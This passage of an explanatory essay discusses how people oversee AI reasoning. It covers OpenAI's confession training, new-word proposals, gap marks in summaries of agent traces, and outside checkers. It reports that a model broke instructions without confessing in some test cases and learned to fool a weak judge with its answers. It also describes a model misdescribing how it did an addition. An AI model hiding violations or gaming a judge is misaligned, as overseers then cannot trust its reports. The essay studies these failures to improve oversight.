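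In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. The percentage appears to be out of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If so, a model that broke instructions in 40 percent of cases, for example, would have failed to confess 11 percent of its violations.

OpenAI also used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to reward both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more honest, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures. OpenAI thinks an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent lie. It calls the work a proof of concept and says the work involved relatively little training.

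In a confession, the invented agent might admit that it hadn't established why the test failed, which would give an overseer enough reason to return to the trace. But OpenAI designed confessions to report whether a model followed its instructions, and they don't explain how it reached its answer.

### New words

A summarizer that replaces a model's word "skinny" with "has no timezone" may be wrong about what the model meant. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose giving new names to concepts that models have and people lack. They argue that a familiar word encourages people to assume that the model means what they mean by it. A new word would lead people to expect a difference, and they could still use it in ordinary sentences.

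They admit that people could describe any such concept in existing words, but they think long descriptions would be impractical. Someone without the word "house" would have to explain the idea every time and couldn't form the word "houseboat".

So far the researchers have tested the idea only on a small scale. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, one of Google's open models, and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word. For one such word, Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them itself, and the researchers trained the word to stand for the difference between its highest-scored and lowest-scored responses. When they later asked for responses that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for responses that were extremely "not good".

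A new word lets people request what Gemma prefers, but they still have to work out what that is. One clue is that a recipe Gemma wrote in response to the word was effusive and used rich language. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tries to get a definition by asking a model many questions about its new word and having Gemini summarize the replies. For a word trained to produce incorrect answers, the summary mentioned incorrect answers, but not every question worked for every word.

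Both papers deal with words that researchers added on purpose. It is harder to check a gloss of a word that the agent started using on its own, because nobody knows what the word should mean. One test would be to replace "skinny" with "missing a timezone" in the trace, restart the agent from that point many times, and see whether it behaves as it did before. If it did, the gloss would be good enough for that passage.

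Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They judge a word by whether people can use it to communicate something useful to the model.

### What the marker can't see

The main objection to gap marks is that they depend on what the marker knows. A summarizer has both the trace and its own summary, so it can mark the differences between them, but it can't mark what is missing from the trace. The invented agent blames time zones in its first words, perhaps because time zone bugs are common or because a comment in the code misled it. If the reason isn't in the trace, it won't be in any of the three versions.

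The agent may not have access to the reason either. When Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, it had presumably detected no gap to report. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't detected its own mistake. That is reassuring about the model's honesty, but it means that marks are likely to be missing where the model is wrong about itself.

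Readers may then trust the unmarked text too much. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this effect with news headlines. Their two experiments involved 6,739 people in the United States, according to Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*.

Something other than the model could mark the gaps. For a coding agent, software could compare the summary with a record of the commands the agent ran. If the agent ran the test only three times, the record would show it, even if the summary gave a different number. For steps that leave no such record, the tool in *When the Chain Breaks* searches the web for evidence about factual claims and translates reasoning steps into formulas that a logic program can check. One user following the tool's diagram found that DeepSeek-R1 had gathered facts about the baseball player Roy White, then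 moved on without comparing him with the others. An overseer could use such a diagram to find the abandoned idea in line 5.

That tool misses some wrong steps and marks many correct ones. If a trace had 100 checkable steps, 10 of them wrong, the tool would mark about 26 steps at the rates in its test, including 8 of the wrong ones. Of the 74 unmarked steps, 2 would be wrong, or just under 3 percent. Readers would be right to trust the unmarked steps more than the average step, but only because the tool had checked them. If it had checked only half the trace, readers would need to know which half. Marks in a summary could distinguish claims that passed a check from claims that nobody checked, as the "verified" labels do for headlines.

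Independent checks work less well for what happens inside the model. A verbalizer could look for doubts that the agent didn't write down, but verbalizers make so many false claims that any gaps they marked would need checking too.

The other reply is to include a standing statement of what the rendering was made from. In Ki and colleagues' experiment, a note above the question table explained that one set of answers came from a back-translation. When their error detector found nothing, readers saw the message "AI did not detect any errors", which describes the check without promising that the translation is right. A statement for the invented summary might read:

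> A second model wrote this summary from the agent's notes. It did not see the agent's internal state or the record of commands. Nobody has checked the unmarked claims.

No experiment described here tested such a statement on readers of model reasoning, and people may ignore it. Chatbots already carry general warnings that they make mistakes, and Villavicencio and colleagues point out that users often accept wrong answers anyway. A statement of sources is at least more specific, since an overseer who reads that the summarizer never saw the record of commands knows to check that record.
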